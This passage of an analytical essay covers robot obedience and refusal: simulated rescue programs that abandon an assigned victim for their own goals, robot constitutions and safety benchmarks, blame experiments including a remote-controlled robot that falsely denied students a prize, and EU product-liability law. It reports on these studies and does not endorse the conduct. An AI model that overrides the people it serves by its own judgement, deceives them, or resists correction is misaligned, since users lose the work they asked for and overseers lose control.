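Milli and colleagues use that tendency to detect when a robot's model is incomplete. The robot follows its first ten orders unconditionally and checks how often its own estimate from a single order would have led it to do the same. If its estimates often conflict with the orders, its model is probably missing something, and it keeps following orders. In simulations, this robot did better than one without the check when its model was incomplete, and just as well when the model was complete. They conclude that robots should eventually decide for themselves when to follow orders, but for now should err on the side of obedience.

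Their robot never obeys in the strict sense, even when it does exactly what its owner says. It treats an order as evidence of what she prefers, and would act the same way if it had learned her preference by other means. Its only aim is to give her what she wants, and it ignores her orders only in pursuit of that aim, so low obedience on this measure isn't a sign that the robot has a will of its own.

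### Abandoning an assigned rescue

Other researchers give a machine goals besides fulfilling its user's wishes. *Moral Rebel Agents* (Muñoz-Avila, Aha and Rizzo, 2026) compares five programs that control a simulated rescue vehicle. The user orders the vehicle to save a particular victim. On the way, it may come across other victims and may have to choose between going through a hazard zone and going around it.

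Each program ran on the same 1,000 random maps. Every map had 20 by 20 squares, five victims and five hazard zones. The vehicle could carry two people and had 45 units of time to reach a victim. Entering a hazard zone always counted as breaking a norm, and in one version of the experiment it also took extra time. The table gives the results for the version without the extra time.

| Program | Stops for other victims | Avoids hazard zones | Protects the assigned rescue | Assigned rescues completed |
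|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amoral | No | No | No | 100% |
| Utilitarian | Yes | No | No | 63.3% |
| Deontic | No | Yes | No | 81.1% |
| Utilitarian-deontic | Yes | Yes | No | 50.7% |
| Dutiful | Yes | Yes | Yes | 81.1% |

The amoral program carries out the order. The dutiful program stops for another victim only if it can still reach the assigned one in time. It saved an average of 1.54 people per map, compared with 1.36 for the utilitarian-deontic program. Muñoz-Avila and colleagues illustrate the difference with an order to rescue John. The utilitarian program goes first to Sheila, who is nearby, and John's time runs out. The dutiful program leaves Sheila, rescues John, and then picks up a third victim, Max.

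When hazard zones caused delays, the amoral program, which only followed orders, completed 72.6 per cent of its assigned rescues, while the deontic program, which also had a moral rule, completed 81.3 per cent. The amoral program lost time because it drove straight through the hazards without allowing for the delay. A better route planner might have closed the gap without any moral rule.

The utilitarian program also fails for a technical reason. It compares its present situation with the one in which it has just picked up Sheila. Having her on board is worth 50 points, minus the time it takes to reach her. John is usually still alive then, so the program doesn't count his later death, which would subtract 100 points. A human utilitarian would look further ahead. The experiment shows the effects of five sets of rules on a grid, but it is weak evidence about utilitarians or duty.

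"Rebel" is a strong word for any of these programs, which depart from the user's order according to a formula that the researchers wrote. Muñoz-Avila and colleagues leave open whether the programs have genuine intentions or only states that play the same role. In the dutiful program, however, the order limits which other goals the program may pursue. This feature matters for obeying, and it resembles Raz's idea that an order excludes certain reasons. The dutiful program is the most sophisticated of the five and gives orders the most weight, since it treats its assignment as a commitment, at least in its calculations.

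### Rules in ordinary language

The programs described so far use rules written in logic or arithmetic. The European Parliament stated in 2017 that Asimov's Laws could not be converted into machine code, but a robot run by a language model can be given its rules in English. *Generating Robot Constitutions & Benchmarks for Semantic Safety* (2025) describes ways to generate such rules, called robot constitutions, automatically and tailor them to a particular setting. A program can also amend a constitution to improve the model's judgements on a benchmark called ASIMOV. The rule that stops a robot may therefore be one that no person wrote, although people chose the benchmark used to improve it.

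The benchmark concerns "semantic safety", the common-sense precautions that no list of forbidden movements would cover, such as not leaving a plastic bowl on a hot stove. *Gemini Robotics 1.5* (2025) introduced a second version, which added video, tasks with physical constraints, and scenarios based on real injuries. Google DeepMind released a further version, ASIMOV-Agentic, with its Gemini Robotics 2 models in July 2026. According to *Gemini Robotics 2 brings whole body intelligence to robots* (Parada, 2026), it measures whether the model that plans a robot's actions refuses unsafe requests to its other software, predicts whether a task is possible, and asks a person for help when it is uncertain. These tests resemble Briggs and Scheutz's conditions of permissibility and capacity.

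Google's announcement gives no scores for ASIMOV-Agentic, as Utomo (2026), in *Gemini Robotics 2*, notes, and leaves them to a separate technical report. It does include two other safety tests, for which Utomo lists the figures:

| Model | Follows safety instructions | Detects people within a metre |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini Robotics ER 1.6 (April 2026) | 47.2% | 51.1% |
| Gemini Robotics ER 2 (July 2026) | 97.9% | 93.0% |

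Earlier results were poor, though they come from different tests and can't be compared directly with the 97.9 per cent. *Vision-Language-Action Safety*, a survey from April 2026, reports a benchmark on which the most cautious of eight systems rejected only 10 per cent of plainly hazardous tasks. It also describes AgentSafe, a set of 1,350 hazardous tasks based on Asimov's Three Laws. Many systems noticed the hazards in those tasks but made unsafe plans anyway.

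As the name of Google's test, "Safety Instruction Following", suggests, a robot that does well on it by refusing its user is following someone else's instruction. The same is true of a robot with a constitution. When it declines to put the bowl on the stove, it obeys its developer instead of its owner, so its refusal raises the question of whose orders it puts first.

Del Pinal, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Alignment and the Projectability of Ethical Personas*, tested what happens when a model's constitution requires it to be subordinate. They started with a small language model that they had trained to help with anything, and that gave unsafe answers to more than 90 per cent of the harmful requests in their tests. They then trained copies on answers that another model had revised to fit one of four constitutions. Three came from ethical theories: consequentialism, Kantian duty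 and virtue ethics. The fourth, "Subordinate", came from Aristotle's account of an agent whose goals a rational authority must set from outside, which is the role he gave to slaves. In this constitution, humans are the authority, and the model is required to value obedience, its assigned function and "beneficial dependence".

All four constitutions made the model much safer. Among copies trained on a wide range of harmful requests, the virtue copy was the safest and the Subordinate copy the least safe. The Subordinate copy also took on its intended character less clearly than the others. It often hedged when asked whether it would defer to authority, although it openly disagreed with deference only 5 per cent of the time.

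The most obedient character was predictably the worst at refusing, since the safety test consists of requests that a model ought to refuse. The result comes from one small model that produces text and does not control a robot. Still, it is a practical objection to the simplest version of the Second Law, because a machine trained to see itself as a servant is worse at recognising orders it should not carry out than one trained on the other constitutions.

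The companies behind the leading language models ask them for more than simple obedience. OpenAI's Model Spec, in its 2025 versions, sets out a "chain of command" that ranks the company's own rules above developers' instructions, and developers' instructions above users'. The constitution that Anthropic published for its Claude models in January 2026 compares a business that deploys Claude to a fairly trusted employer. Under it, Claude may refuse a seriously unethical task as a "conscientious objector", even if the request comes from Anthropic, but should not use deception or sabotage to resist correction. OpenAI's ranking could describe the settings on a machine, but "conscientious objector" normally describes a person with a conscience, so it suggests moral agency more strongly than "obey" does.

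### Interlock or explanation

All these refusals can be understood as safety functions, more flexible than the switch on a microwave door but with the same purpose. People chose the Nao's principle about harm, the states forbidden to the robot with the vases, and the points that the rescue programs add up. Bryson could welcome these machines as better products, with the maker or owner still responsible for a wrong refusal.

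The comparison with an interlock overstates the reliability of robots run by language models. An engineer can establish in advance that opening the microwave door cuts the power. Hansen and Xu (2026), in *Introducing Gemini Robotics ER 2*, report that their model stops a humanoid robot when a person comes near and restarts it only once the area is clear. But Google DeepMind says in *Responsibly advancing AI and robotics* that a similar feature of its earlier models is "not a guaranteed safety-rated system". In the newer model's card, *Gemini Robotics ER 2* (2026), the company tells users not to rely on the model for safety-critical work. A factory that uses such a robot therefore still needs ordinary interlocks.

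Unlike a microwave, the Nao could be persuaded. It gave a reason for refusing, took account of the reply and changed what it did. The reason it gave was the real one, because the program looked up the fact that had blocked the walk. Briggs and colleagues want robots to store their principles explicitly so that they can cite them in this way. Murphy and Woods held that a moral agent must both give and demand explanations. A robot that can give a true explanation and accept a good answer partly meets the first requirement.

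The ability to decline an order for a reason brings a robot closer to meeting the conditions for obeying one, but it does not make the robot answerable. People must also be able to hold the robot itself to what it said and did, and the robot must be able to hold them to what they said. If the person had stepped aside and let the Nao fall, the robot could not have reproached anyone for a broken promise, and the laboratory would have had to ask for the money to repair it.

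## What people infer when robots take or refuse orders

People may blame a robot even if it can't answer for what it does. Bryson's practical worry is that talking about robots as if they were persons makes this more likely, and that the people behind the machine benefit. For them to benefit in this way, people must be willing to blame robots, blaming a robot must lead them to blame its makers or users less, and words such as "obey" must encourage them to blame the robot. Experiments give good evidence that many people will blame a robot, but much less evidence about whether they then blame its makers or users less, or about the effect of particular words.

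### A robot that withholds a prize

In *Do people hold a humanoid robot morally accountable* (Kahn, Kanda and colleagues, 2012), 40 undergraduates each spent 15 minutes with Robovie, a humanoid robot that chatted about bonsai trees and then kept score in a scavenger hunt. Students would win $20 if they found seven items in two minutes. The researchers made the game easy enough for everyone to win, but Robovie told each student they had found only five. According to the University of Washington's *robots fighting wars could be blamed for mistakes on the battlefield* (2012), most students argued with Robovie, and some accused it of lying or cheating.

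In interviews afterwards, 65 per cent of the students held Robovie morally accountable to some degree. With only 40 students, the margin of error is about 15 percentage points either way. On average, they held Robovie less accountable than a person who did the same thing, but more accountable than a vending machine that kept their change. Ackerman reports in *Study Shows That Humans Attribute Moral Accountability to Robots* that half of them thought Robovie was conscious, but only about 30 per cent thought it had emotions. So at least a third of the students must have held Robovie accountable without thinking it had emotions.

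This supports Bryson's view that people readily treat a talking robot as an agent, although Robovie's script encouraged them to. *Time* quotes Robovie telling a student "I am responsible", and Kahn, Kanda and colleagues (2013), in *Coding Manual for the Study*, label this part of the script "Claiming Responsibility" and "Asserting Authority". Earlier in the session, Robovie told the student where to stand and contradicted an experimenter, who apologised. Robovie gave orders and took hardly any, so people might blame a more obedient robot less.

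The interviewers asked students to rate how accountable the person, Robovie and the vending machine were from 1 to 7, but the manual has no such scale for Robovie's designers or operators. A researcher in another room was controlling the robot, so the students blamed a machine for something people had done. Since the researchers had hidden this from the students, the result doesn't show that people excuse a person they know is responsible.

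The University of Washington's announcement draws a lesson for military robots that kill civilians by mistake, though the students in the study stood to lose only $20. A student who feels cheated by a robot scorekeeper has little reason to ask who built it, but after a fatal accident, relatives, reporters and lawyers would all ask.

### Blaming a robot for standing by

*Sacrifice One For the Good of Many?* (Malle, Scheutz and colleagues, 2015) compared how much people blame a robot and a human for the same decision. Its two online experiments, with 316 participants in total, used a version of the trolley problem, in which someone can save several people from a runaway train only by causing the death of one other. Participants blamed the robot more than the human for declining to make the sacrifice.

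In *Blaming the Reluctant Robot*, Komatsu, Malle and Scheutz (2021) tested whether this held in Japan as well as the United States. In their first experiment, 503 Japanese adults read about a coal mine where either a repairman or a state-of-the-art repair robot sees four miners in a train without brakes. Switching the train to a side track would save the four but kill a miner working there. Participants learned what the repairman or robot decided, then used a slider to rate how much blame he or it deserved, from none to the most possible.

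The second experiment used a more disturbing version, in which saving the four meant opening a chute that would drop a worker to his death. The researchers analysed answers from 712 people in Japan and 422 in the United States. The table gives average blame in both experiments.

| Experiment | Decision | Human | Robot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Switch (Japan) | Intervened | 38.3 | 36.3 |
| Switch (Japan) | Did not intervene | 22.0 | 30.4 |
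| Chute (Japan and US) | Intervened | 41.2 | 42.4 |
| Chute (Japan and US) | Did not intervene | 14.3 | 23.7 |

People blamed the robot and the human about equally for intervening, but they blamed the robot more than the human for holding back. The pattern was similar in both countries, although the difference in the American group was not statistically significant on its own.

These averages leave out everyone who refused to treat the robot as a proper target of moral judgement. Some of them wrote that it was only a robot, and others blamed its designers instead. In the chute experiment, they made up 18.7 per cent of those who read about a robot in Japan and 25.1 per cent in the United States, or 151 of 703 people overall. Suppose that all 151 had given the robot no blame, and that they were spread evenly between the two decisions. Average blame for the robot that held back would fall to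 about

*23.7 × (552 ÷ 703) = 18.6,*

which is still above the human's 14.3. But blame for the robot that intervened would fall to about 33.3, well below the human's 41.2. Whether people blame robots more than humans therefore depends partly on whether the average includes those who think that blaming a robot makes no sense.

About a fifth of participants already took something like Bryson's position. The answers of the other four-fifths support her suspicion that most people will blame a machine if asked to. However, participants who assigned blame on a slider may not have meant moral blame. People also blame a wet road for an accident, and some participants may have meant only that a good rescue robot should have saved the four miners.

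Komatsu and colleagues suggest that people find it easier to imagine themselves in the repairman's place and sympathise with his hesitation. If so, the robot gets extra blame because it seems *less* like a person, which is nearly the reverse of what Bryson fears from personifying language. Three further studies in *AI in the Sky*, by Malle, Thapa Magar and Scheutz, used a national security dilemma. People again held humans and artificial agents to the same norms but blamed them to different degrees.

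The word "reluctant" in the title of the Japanese and American study could mislead readers, because nobody in the mine gives the robot an order to refuse. The results therefore don't show how people would judge a robot that ignored a foreman's order to pull the switch.

### Unwilling or unable

A robot that seems unwilling to do its job comes closer to disobedience. Van der Woerdt and Haselager (2019), in *When robots appear to have a mind*, showed 63 people seven videos of a Nao robot failing at tasks. In one, it had to put a toy giraffe in a box. Half the participants saw the giraffe slip from the robot's hands, as if the robot lacked the ability. The other half saw it grasp the giraffe properly and then throw it away, as if unwilling to make the effort.

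Participants rated each robot's agency, meaning control over the situation and the ability to make its own decisions, on a scale from 1 to 5. The clumsy robot averaged 2.12, and the unwilling robot, which threw things away, averaged 2.80. Average blame was also higher for the unwilling robot, at 2.04 compared with 1.55. But participants were no angrier with it and no keener to sell it or put it away, whereas people tend to get angry with a student who fails a test because he went to parties, and refuse to help him.

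This is some evidence that people see more agency in a robot when it appears to refuse. The evidence about blame is weaker, because blame stayed low for both robots and the unwilling one was also less predictable. When van der Woerdt and Haselager controlled for predictability, the difference in agency shrank but remained, while the difference in blame disappeared. People may blame the unwilling robot partly because they didn't expect what it did.

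A robot's appearance also affects how people judge it. Van der Woerdt and Haselager describe earlier experiments by Malle and colleagues in which people blamed a humanoid robot about as much as a human for a decision that broke social norms, but blamed a mechanical-looking robot much less. That supports Bryson's advice to builders to avoid a human shape where they can, and it suggests that redesigning a robot may change people's judgments more than rewording its manual would.

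Van der Woerdt and Haselager also mention the experiment most relevant to orders. In 2006, Kim and Hinds found that people working with a robot on a shared task considered it less responsible for accuracy if it moved on users' instructions than if it moved by itself. The finding is about responsibility for getting a job done, not moral blame, but it suggests that people treat a robot under orders somewhat like a human subordinate, whose orders partly excuse him. If the same is true of blame, people would blame a robot that plainly obeys less than one that acts on its own initiative. Van der Woerdt and Haselager don't report whether people considered those instructing the robot more responsible as a result.

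### Protests and improper requests

Robots can also influence the people who command them. In *When Robots Object*, Briggs, McConnell and Scheutz studied what happens when someone orders a robot to do something it ought to object to. Earlier work had found that a robot's appearance did not seem to affect how receptive people were to its protest. But all the robots in that work had spoken aloud, so people might have been reacting to the voice rather than the objection. The newer experiment found that a protest in words could work even when it was not spoken aloud.

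Someone who drops an order after a robot protests may think that the robot has a will of its own, or only that it has detected a problem, as a car has when a dashboard light comes on. They may also pity the robot. In Popular Science's *Researchers tortured robots to test the limits of human empathy*, a researcher named Wieringa says that people feel guiltier about mistreating a robot if it can pretend to be in distress. Their guilt suggests that they see the robot as a moral patient, but they can feel guilty without holding it responsible for anything.

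A robot that goes along with a bad order may do more harm than one that protests. Jackson and Williams (2019), in *Language-Capable Robots may Inadvertently Weaken Human Moral Norms*, showed online participants a video of a Pepper robot in a laboratory where a computer was running an experiment. Participants rated, from 1 to 7, how permissible it would be for the robot to knock over one of the computers, and how permissible they thought the robot would consider it. Then 29 of them watched a man tell the robot to knock over "the computer", and the robot asked whether he meant the one on the left or the right. Another 29 saw the same exchange with "inspect" instead of "knock over". Everyone then answered both questions again.

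People who had heard the robot ask which computer to knock over became more inclined than the "inspect" group to think that the robot would approve of the act, and more tolerant of it themselves. Both differences were about one standard deviation, which psychologists consider large, and in each case the data were more than 300 times more likely if the groups differed than if they did not.

Jackson and Williams point out that the man's request alone might have changed people's minds. Their later experiment with the cash box makes this less likely to be the whole explanation, because both groups heard the same request and only the robot's reply differed. Another difficulty is that asking what a robot "would believe" about permissibility invites people to credit it with moral beliefs, and the researchers had begun the 2019 experiment by telling participants that robots should behave ethically.

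These results partly support Bryson, because people seem to infer a moral attitude from a robot's words, even from a routine request for clarification. But the harm is different from the one she describes. The participants' own standards weakened, and the experiment didn't measure whether they blamed the man less for giving the order.

It also didn't measure whether giving orders to machines changes how people talk to one another. Gunkel's worry about mechanical slaves raises that possibility, which is especially relevant to children who grow up with voice assistants. To test it, researchers would need to compare how two similar groups of children or adults speak to other people after one group has spent weeks commanding an assistant and the other has not. Jackson and Williams took their measurements right after a ten-second video. They wrote in 2019 that it was unknown whether the effects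 they found would arise with an assistant such as Siri, or how long they would last.

### Does blaming the robot excuse anyone?

*Who is responsible?* (2025) makes the most direct case for Bryson's fear. It argues that blaming a robot scapegoats something that cannot be responsible and makes it harder to pinpoint the people who should be held responsible, often the manufacturer or designer. This is an argument about how blaming robots affects moral practice, and the paper recommends testing how people actually react.

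The argument is plausible, but as with the privates and commanders at Abu Ghraib, blaming one party need not mean blaming another less. Somebody could be furious with a delivery robot for running over her foot and just as furious with the company that sent it. The students who argued with Robovie might have given its makers a 7 as well, if the interviewers had asked. Komatsu and colleagues asked each participant about either the repairman or the robot, but not both, and van der Woerdt and Haselager asked about blame and its consequences only for the robot. These studies show that people attribute agency or blame to robots, but can't show whether people excuse humans as a result.

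Some findings count against the fear. In *Guilty Artificial Minds* (2021), participants judged a human, a company or a robot in otherwise identical cases, which varied in whether the agent knew its action might do harm and whether harm followed. They generally blamed the robot somewhat less than the human. They also blamed the robot less when harm occurred than when it didn't. People normally blame a human more when harm occurs. For example, a driver who runs a red light gets more blame if he hits somebody.

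One explanation for the reversal is that people become wary of blaming a robot when somebody has been hurt, because they sense that a human ought to answer for it. That would be reassuring for Bryson. The results for the company are also reassuring, because participants blamed it almost exactly as much as they blamed a human. They apparently have no general difficulty blaming organisations, and most robots come from organisations.

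Lee, Ruijten and colleagues (2021) tested whether people were willing to blame or punish a robot that admitted to having done wrong. In two online studies with videos, people were sometimes willing to punish it, but in the laboratory they wanted neither to blame nor to punish it. Meeting a robot in person doesn't always have this effect. Kahn and colleagues also put students in a room with a robot, Robovie, and most of them held it accountable. Those students had just lost $20 to a robot that insisted it was right, and an apology might have made them more lenient.

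### Testing the word itself

None of these experiments varies the word "obey". The nearest is *A Robot by Any Other Frame* (2020), which tested whether describing a robot as having more or less of a mind changes how people see it. The description made a difference in online experiments, but not when participants met a real robot. The wording of a news report about a robot accident could still matter a good deal, because most people who form an opinion about the accident will only read about it, much as the online participants did. The result is therefore less damaging to Bryson than it first looks, even though it suggests that a robot's presence matters more than what people say about it.

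In *When Robots Say No* (2025), a supervisor asks a robot to carry a crate stacked above its rated capacity. In one version of the story, the robot lifts it anyway. In another it refuses because it is worried about hurting somebody, and in a third it says that it can't lift the crate safely but can fetch a dolly. Participants rate each response from 1 to 7 on several points, including blame if something goes wrong. These versions differ in what the robot does. A test of Bryson's worry would have to keep the robot's behaviour the same and change only the description, and the story could easily be adapted to do that.

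An experiment could test whether words like "obeyed" and "disobeyed" affect how much people blame a robot. In one story, a nurse orders a hospital robot to take a trolley to another ward, and on the way it knocks a patient over. Half the participants would read that the robot "obeyed" the order, and the other half that it "carried out" the order. In a second story, the nurse shouts at the robot to stop and it keeps going. Some participants would read that it "disobeyed" her, and others that it "did not stop". Every version of the second story would have to give the same cause, such as a faulty microphone, because readers could otherwise reasonably take "disobeyed" to mean that the robot had heard her. Other groups would read both stories with a human porter instead of the robot, to test whether the verbs affect blame for people in the same way.

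Participants should rate the robot, the nurse and the manufacturer separately, each from 0 to 100. If they had to divide 100 points among the three, any blame for the robot would automatically come off somebody else, and the experiment would produce the result Bryson fears by arithmetic alone. These invented averages show what separate ratings could reveal:

| | Robot | Nurse | Manufacturer |
|---|---|---|---|
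| Neutral wording | 10 | 20 | 60 |
| Personifying wording adds blame | 30 | 20 | 60 |
| Personifying wording moves blame to the robot | 30 | 15 | 45 |
| Personifying wording moves blame to the nurse | 10 | 40 | 40 |

If the wording leads people to blame the robot more without blaming anyone else less, they are mistaken about the robot, but the manufacturer is still held responsible. Bryson's fear that blaming robots will let manufacturers avoid responsibility would come true if the robot's blame rating rose while the manufacturer's fell.

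The experiment would have to be large. By a common rule of thumb, researchers need about 16/*d*² people in each group for an 80 per cent chance of detecting a difference of *d* standard deviations. Komatsu and colleagues cite an average effect of 0.25 for the difference between robots and humans in a series of American studies. An effect of that size would require

*16 ÷ 0.25² = 256*

people per group, and changing a single verb probably matters less than replacing a man with a robot. If *d* were 0.1, each group would need 1,600 people.

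"Disobeyed" seems more likely than "obeyed" to shift blame to the robot, because it hints more strongly at agency. "Obeyed" reminds readers that somebody gave an order, and Kim and Hinds's result suggests that a robot seems less responsible when it follows instructions. The word might therefore shift blame to the nurse, who could not have known that the robot was badly made. The manufacturer would still benefit, even though nobody had mistaken its robot for a moral agent.

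## Who answers in law when a robot carries out an instruction

When a hospital robot knocks a patient over, a court has to decide who compensates her, regardless of whom the public blames. If robots are ordinary products, as Bryson holds, then ordinary product law should be able to settle this, even when the robot had to interpret its instructions. In 2017 the European Parliament considered the alternative possibility that some robots might one day pay for the damage themselves.

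### Asimov's Laws in the European Parliament

The idea came from a committee report by Mady Delvaux, a member of the Parliament from Luxembourg. Her draft, *Civil Law Rules on Robotics* (Delvaux, 2016), also proposed that people must regard Asimov's Laws as directed at the designers, producers and operators of robots until robots "become or are made self-aware", if they ever do. On this wording, a self-aware robot might have to obey the Laws itself.

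*Civil Law Rules on Robotics*, which the European Parliament adopted as a resolution in February 2017, leaves that condition out. It applies the Laws to designers, producers and operators, even when their robots have "built-in autonomy and self-learning". The reason given in both versions is that the Laws cannot be converted into machine code, but that reason is unnecessary, because a rule can apply to people even if a machine can be programmed to follow it. Police fine drivers for speeding even though car makers can program a speed limit into a car.

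Other changes went in the same direction. Delvaux's draft called for rules on how to hold a machine "partly or entirely" responsible for what it does, whereas the adopted text raises the question of whether new rules are needed to clarify the liability of the various parties involved. It also states that, at least for the present, responsibility must lie with a human. A code of conduct in the annex describes "humans, not robots, as the responsible agents", which is almost the wording of the second British Principle.

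Yet the resolution also asked the European Commission, which proposes EU laws, to consider a special legal status for robots in the long run, so that the most sophisticated ones could become "electronic persons responsible for making good any damage they may cause". This was the last of six options, after compulsory insurance, compensation funds and a public register. According to IEEE Spectrum's *Building Robots Without Ever Having to Say You're Sorry*, Delvaux compared the status to that of companies, which can do business, limit their liability, and sue or be sued. The resolution passed by 396 votes to 123, with 85 abstentions, but the Commission did not have to follow it, according to EU Reporter's *#Robots and #ArtificialIntelligence*.

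Critics focused on the sixth option. In *Thoughts on the EU's draft report on robotics* (Robohub, 2017), Winfield praised much of the report but called personhood "the solution to a problem that doesn't exist". In April 2018 more than 150 experts in robotics, AI, law, medicine and ethics sent the Commission an open letter that described the idea as "ideological and nonsensical and non-pragmatic" (Euronews, 2018). The letter had 257 signatories by 8 June (RENFORCE Blog, 2018).

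According to Gizmodo, the signatories rejected the claim that liability for what self-learning machines do would be impossible to prove. They said this claim overrated existing robots and was influenced too much by science fiction. They also argued that no existing kind of legal personhood would suit a robot. If a robot were a person in the way humans are, it would hold human rights, such as the right to dignity. A company needs people to represent and direct it, and a trust needs a human trustee.

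The point about human rights is the weaker one, because a legislature can give an artificial person a few rights and withhold the rest. The point about companies is better because Parliament wanted a solution for cases where nobody could trace the harm to a particular human, and the comparison with companies helps least in those cases.

### What an electronic person would add

Bryson, Diamantis and Grant develop this second point in their 2017 paper. They accept that the law could make robots persons. Legal personhood is a bundle of rights and duties, and a legislature can give some of them to almost anything, as New Zealand has done with a river. They ask whether legal personhood for robots would serve the people whom the law exists to protect.

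They see two dangers. The first is that people would use robots as shields against liability. They compare this to the International Tin Council, which a group of states set up and used to try to corner the world tin market. When the price collapsed, the Council could not pay its debts, and its creditors could not recover the money from the states because their contracts were with the Council. Courts can look behind a company to the people who control it, but they do so rarely and unpredictably.

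The second danger is that a robot alone might be liable. Injured people could then recover only what was in its account, and a court could not usefully imprison it or make it apologise. Suppose the law required a maker to put €50,000 into each robot's account, and one robot injured three people whose losses came to €40,000 each. If only the robot were liable, €70,000 of the €120,000 in claims would go unpaid, and the maker would owe nothing more.

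A defender of electronic persons can reply that compulsory insurance would cover the shortfall. That would protect the three victims, but it doesn't require personhood, since cars have had compulsory insurance for decades without being persons. Robot personhood therefore seems either dangerous or unnecessary for injured people.

The European Parliament soon came to agree. In a second resolution, *Civil liability regime for artificial intelligence* (2020), passed by 626 votes to 25 with 40 abstentions, it concluded that AI systems do not need legal personality, because the harm they cause is nearly always the result of someone "building, deploying or interfering with the systems". The annexed draft law states that AI systems have no human conscience and that "their sole task is to serve humanity". Parliament had dropped the idea of electronic personhood but still described AI as a servant,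 much as Bryson had in 2010.

Some American states, including Idaho in 2022 and Utah in 2024, have passed statutes that deny legal personhood to AI. Idaho's also covers animals, inanimate objects and the environment. *Legal Personhood of Potential People* finds, from legislative records and interviews, that state legislators used genetics to decide who can be a person, an idea carried over from laws that make embryos persons. These statutes stop a manufacturer from arguing that its robot should pay, but they don't decide which human should. Catholic World News reported that Pope Leo XIV told AI scientists on 30 October 2026 that giving AI systems rights or legal personhood risks obscuring human responsibility.

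### European law on robots as products

Under product liability, the maker of a defective product has to compensate the people it injures, even if the maker was not careless. The European Union has had such a law since 1985, but lawyers disagreed about whether software was a product. Its replacement, *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024), counts software as a product. It applies to products that first reach the market after 8 December 2026, and member states have until 9 December 2026 to write it into national law. Older products stay under the 1985 rules, so two identical robots supplied a week apart may come under different laws.

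Several of its provisions suit robots that take instructions. Software counts as a product. When a court decides whether a robot is defective, it must consider how people can be expected to use the robot and how any ability to learn after sale affects its safety. A manufacturer is usually not liable for a defect that arose after the product was sold, unless the defect came from software, or from a missing safety update, that was still under the manufacturer's control.

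The European Union's *Liability for defective products* (2024) explains in its recitals, which help courts interpret its articles, that software counts as a product even when it runs in the cloud, and that a company providing an AI system counts as a manufacturer. A voice assistant used to control a product can be a component of that product. A manufacturer that designs a product able to develop unexpected behaviour remains liable for the harm this behaviour causes.

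The articles and these recitals treat a spoken order as only a way of using a product. That is very close to Bryson's position, and it makes whether the robot "obeyed" irrelevant to the claim. Foreseeable use also includes some misuse, for example by a distracted adult or a child. A printed warning alone does not make an otherwise defective product safe.

Unlike liability law, which applies after an accident, safety law is meant to prevent one. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* (2023) sets safety requirements for machinery, which Pilz's *Guide to the Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* (2023) lists as mandatory from 20 January 2027. According to the regulation's table of contents, its third annex deals separately with control devices, starting and stopping. The European Parliament's *Regulation on machinery products* explains that an outside body must assess any safety component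 that uses machine learning to change its own behaviour. But the regulation exempts many household appliances, which may well include home robots.

The EU's AI Act imposes further duties on "high-risk" AI systems, including human oversight and a way to halt the system. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026) reports that an amendment known as the Digital Omnibus was published in July 2026. The amendment postponed these duties to December 2027 or August 2028, depending on the system. It also exempted machinery from the Act's technical high-risk requirements, so that manufacturers can follow machinery law instead, according to EUROGIP's *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230*. Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) shows that only a handful of the Act's articles still apply to high-risk AI in machinery. A home robot that falls outside machinery law is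 not covered by this exemption, and whether the high-risk duties apply to it depends on which other product law covers it.

Technical standards supply the engineering detail. ISO 10218, revised in 2025, covers industrial robots, and ISO 13482 covers personal care robots, including mobile servants. Following these standards is normally voluntary, but doing so helps a manufacturer show that it took safety seriously.

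| | Commands | Foreseeable misuse | Stopping |
|---|---|---|---|
| Product Liability Directive | A voice-control service can be a component | Counts towards whether the product is defective | No separate rule, but failing to stop may show a defect |
| Machinery Regulation | Requirements for control devices and starting | The manufacturer must allow for it when assessing risks | The machine must have a control that stops it safely |
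| AI Act, high-risk systems | People must be able to oversee and override the system | Part of risk management | A stop button or similar procedure |
| ISO 13482 | The robot's wrong decisions must not create unacceptable risk | Part of the risk assessment | Emergency and protective stops |

The British standard BS 8611, published in 2016 and updated in 2023, is a voluntary guide to ethical hazards and how to reduce them. Unlike the others, it does not specify controls or stop buttons. One hazard it lists is giving robots human characteristics without good reason, which makes it the only one of these documents to address Bryson's worry about how people see robots.

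### A hot pan on the table

Suppose a mother in an EU country buys a newly made home robot in 2027. One company built the robot, and another supplies the language model that interprets speech and plans the robot's actions. After lunch, the mother's visiting brother tells the robot, "Clear the table." A pan of hot soup is still on the table, and the robot's arm knocks it onto her four-year-old daughter.

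**The maker.** The girl's lawyer must prove her injury, a defect in the robot, and a causal link between the two. A robot is defective if it lacks the safety the public is entitled to expect. Tables often have hot pans on them, and small children are often nearby. People who say "clear the table" don't list what is on it, and a robot that needed a list would be much less useful. The family therefore has a strong case.

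However, an accident doesn't prove a defect. If the girl had run into the robot from behind while it carried the pan slowly and carefully, a court might find that the robot was as safe as anyone could expect. It is unclear whether judges will compare such a robot with a careful adult or with other robots. The directive says only that a robot is not defective merely because a better one exists.

The family also can't see how the robot reached its decision. If their claim is plausible, the court can order the maker to disclose evidence, such as the robot's records, and must presume a defect if the maker refuses. If the technology still makes proof excessively difficult, the lawyer only has to show that a defect was likely, and the maker can try to rebut this. The maker might argue that nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific knowledge of the time. That would be hard to argue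 about a hot pan, because developers already test models on hazards such as a plastic bowl on a hot stove.

If the model made the robot defective, the model's supplier is liable too. The girl can claim her full compensation from either company, and the two can then argue over their shares. If the supplier is outside the EU, she may be able to claim from its importer or representative instead.

The supplier has a defence if the fault lay in the robot's design or in instructions the robot's maker gave the supplier. The supplier might argue that it told the maker not to rely on the model for safety, and that the maker should have fitted a sensor to keep the arm away from hot objects. Google DeepMind gives a similar warning about one of its models. The defence could move the cost from one company to the other, but the girl should still be compensated, because a robot without the sensor would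 itself be defective.

It would be harder to determine who is liable if the mother had replaced the robot's model with one she found online. The robot's maker could argue that the robot was safe when it left the maker's control. Altering a robot for her own household would not make the mother a manufacturer, and a volunteer who published the model outside any business would not be liable under the directive. The girl might then be able to claim only from her mother.

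The directive imposes no liability on people merely for owning or using a product, so national law determines whether the mother is liable as the robot's owner. In most countries, that would depend on whether she was careless, for example by ignoring a recall notice or leaving her daughter alone with the robot. French law can also make the keeper of a thing liable for the harm it causes without proof of carelessness.

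In 2020 the European Parliament proposed treating the operator of an AI system rather like the owner of a car. Operators of high-risk systems would be liable even without fault. For other systems, a court would presume the operator was at fault unless they proved otherwise. The European Commission proposed a more modest directive in 2022 but withdrew it in 2025, so operators remain subject to 27 sets of national rules.

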